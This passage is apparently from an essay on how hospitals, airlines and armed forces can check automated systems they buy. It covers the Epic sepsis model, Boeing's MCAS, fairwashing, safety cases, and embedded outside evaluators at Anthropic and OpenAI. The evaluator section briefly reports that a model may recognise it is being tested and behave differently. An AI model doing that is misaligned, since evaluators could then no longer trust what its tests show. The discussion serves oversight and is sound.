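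Epic overhauled the model in 2022, changing its definition of when sepsis begins and making it less dependent on doctors' orders. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The older version did help in one randomised trial, at an emergency department in Cleveland, where patients whose carers saw its warnings got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the others. Local training should make the model fit better, but it also means that studies from Michigan or Cleveland no longer describe what other hospitals have installed, so each buyer has to test its own version.

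From January 2025, a US federal rule required suppliers of certified health-record software to give users details of how they built and tested predictive models, but in December 2025 the government proposed dropping the requirement.

### Explanations that make a biased model look fair

Some explanations are unfaithful by mistake, like the heatmaps that barely changed when researchers scrambled the network, but someone can also make one unfaithful on purpose. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues named this practice "fairwashing" in 2019, and several groups have since confirmed that an explanation can make a biased model look fair. In a 2020 study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, people with some legal training were far more willing to trust an untrustworthy model for bail decisions after seeing a misleading explanation of it.

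These were laboratory demonstrations and are not evidence that any supplier of emergency systems has done the same, but they do mean that a buyer should not accept a supplier's explanations as proof that a system treats people fairly. A hospital can instead compare how often the alarm misses sepsis in different groups of its own patients. All it needs from the supplier is permission to run the software. A competent outsider with access to the model can then check whether the explanations match what it does.

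### What can stand in for good faith

In Baier's example, shoppers who had stopped trusting each other relied on guards. Buyers of automated systems can arrange similar safeguards, and they need more of them where operators check less. EASA suggests that an AI tool used inside an aviation organisation may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output unverified, EASA suggests that the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. By that logic, the systems discussed here need the most scrutiny because their operators have the least time to verify outputs.

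Independent testing on local data would have revealed the sepsis model's shortcomings, and such testing is often feasible. A hospital needs roughly 100 sepsis cases to estimate the share an alarm catches to within about 10 percentage points. If 7% of patients have sepsis, that means about 1,400 admissions, which a large hospital can take from a few weeks of stored records. Rare failures are much harder to find. A military force that wants to be 95% sure that a classifier mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles less than once in 10,000 encounters would need about 30,000 test encounters with no mistakes. Tests on stored records also cannot show how staff will respond to the alerts.

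A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, with evidence for each step. This lets an outsider find the weak step. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic in this way and judged that the written argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But a safety case covers only the hazards its writers thought of, and it can become a formality. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

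Audit access lets an outsider read a designer's internal records. An auditor who had read Boeing's simulator results would have found the ten-second reaction. Auditors miss anything that nobody wrote down or that falls outside the agreed scope, and a designer who knows when they are coming can prepare.

Incident reports can reveal failures that no test included, if operators notice them and describe them fully. The crew who saved the Lion Air aircraft the night before it crashed reported faulty airspeed and altitude readings. They did not report that the nose had kept dropping or that they had switched off the stabiliser motors, so the next crew did not know the full extent of the problem. Silent failures are even harder to report. If a sepsis alarm never sounds, staff are likely to think they missed the signs themselves.

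Lawsuits can expose a design fault only after it has caused harm, though they can force internal documents into the open, and the prospect of paying damages gives designers a reason to look for faults earlier. A new EU directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if a company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose. Military suppliers have more protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. The last condition gives contractors a reason to disclose dangers they know about, but not to search for others.

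Employees often know about a problem long before anyone outside does, and legal protection makes it safer for them to report it. The House committee cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did approval work on the FAA's behalf. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Congress extended whistleblower protection to aircraft manufacturers' employees in 2020. Such protection does not help with mistakes that nobody in the company has noticed, which may include the way the developers of the blood-pressure index chose their data. An employee may also know only some of the facts, so someone has to investigate the report before acting on it.

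### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Two companies that build large AI models have recently begun voluntary, in-depth audits. These mostly concern the risks of the models themselves, not their use in hospitals or cockpits. They are still relevant here because armed forces already use such models, and few suppliers of any kind have published as much about what an outsider may see and disclose.

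Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before then, and that the danger may depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. It adds that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in the test a poor guide to how it behaves otherwise.

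In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators see it and publish their evidence and conclusions. It also says evaluators need expertise and should hold no equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

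The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came in November and examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

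Anthropic had the right to veto or redact anything in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and it redacted nothing. But the reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report, whereas the November team had seen far more. Deeper access can make an evaluator's conclusions better informed while leaving the public with less of the evidence behind them.

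A British parliamentary committee has run into this problem. It asked for the full November report, and White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, while accepting that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that reasons for not publishing material do not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Hospitals and air forces could make the same argument, because most of the reasons a supplier gives for not publishing something do not apply to a buyer who signs a confidentiality agreement.

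OpenAI has signed up four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on narrower terms, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and some internal tests, and says this is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

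Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say that it declined.

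Critics think these terms fall well short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Boeing's case supports Von Arx's argument for more access, since much of what investigators eventually learned about MCAS came from messages between employees.

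A company can also end voluntary access whenever it wants. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic objection. The science of these risks is young, companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify, and nobody can develop safety standards from evaluators' private judgment. If the evidence stays hidden, the public depends on the evaluator instead of the company. That is still an improvement when the evaluator is competent and has no stake in the answer, because Hardwig's layperson then has a better reason to believe the claim. But Cotra is right that other experts cannot correct a judgment without seeing the grounds for it.

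Buyers have another reason not to rely too heavily on these reports. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that the software around a model affects what it does, so a weaker model can outperform a stronger one. Evaluating a language model on its own therefore does not establish how a dispatch system built on it will behave in an ambulance control room.

### What disclosure costs designers

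Designers may withhold details of a system for reasons other than hiding faults. A rival could copy a model whose features and weights are public, and a firm that paid for years of clinical data might then never recover the cost. Security is a stronger reason in war. An enemy that learned which flight paths made a Patriot battery classify an aircraft as a missile, or as harmless, could exploit either. Hospital alarms are less likely to be attacked, but someone who knew an alarm's weak points might still tamper with it.

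Disclosure also requires engineers to write the documents, update them after every retraining and answer questions about them, which may be harder for a small firm than for Boeing. Lawyers worry that a frank list of known faults will be used against the company in court. Honest reporting can also lose sales. If one supplier reports an AUC of 0.63 for its alarm and another reports 0.83 using a more lenient method, a hospital that compares only the numbers will buy from the second. Buyers can remove that disadvantage by specifying one method that every bidder must use.

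Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a fact from people who would act differently if they knew it. Disclosure does harm mainly when it reveals how to build a system, which operators rarely need to know. Boeing could have told pilots that the software can push the nose down and relies on one sensor, and competitors would have learned almost nothing useful. Telling nurses that a score closely follows the patient's current blood pressure would reveal just as little. If a limit is itself sensitive, as with the Patriot, the supplier can disclose it to crews and inspectors with security clearance.

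### Questions to ask before buying

A hospital, an airline or an armed force has the most influence over a supplier before signing the contract. Some of the questions below adapt ones EASA proposes for aviation authorities, such as what a system should not be used for and whether the role it gives people is realistic in abnormal conditions.

| Question for the supplier | What a useful answer contains |
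|---|---|
| What is the system for, and what should nobody use it for? | A named task, its users, and the conditions that rule it out, in terms an operator can recognise |
| What can it do without anyone's approval, and could one faulty input set it off? | Every automatic action, the inputs behind it, and what happens when sensors disagree |
| Who measured its performance, and how did they count? | Missed cases and false alarms at the setting the buyer will use, with enough detail to repeat the test |
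| How often is it wrong for cases like the buyer's? | Separate results for relevant groups or conditions, with the number of cases behind each |
| How quickly did operators respond in tests? | Times for ordinary crews, including the slowest, with the other alarms that would sound in a real failure |
| What did the designers leave out of the manual and the explanations? | A list with reasons, shown in confidence if necessary |
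| Which outsiders have examined it, and what could they not see or publish? | The scope, who paid, and any refused requests or redactions |
| What happens when it fails elsewhere, or when developers retrain it? | A deadline for telling every customer, and a new test before the changed version goes into service |
| Can the buyer test it silently on its own data, publish the results and stop using it? | Contract terms that allow all three without a penalty |
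| Who pays if a fault the supplier knew about causes harm? | A clause that leaves the cost with the supplier, and a way for its engineers to warn the buyer directly |

A supplier may have good reasons not to answer some of these questions, and a buyer can often settle for an answer given in confidence or to an inspector both sides accept. If the supplier will not let anyone outside the firm examine the system, the buyer can still use it where a wrong output does little damage or where staff have time to check the output by other means. The buyer should not give it to a crew that has ten seconds to decide whether to fire.
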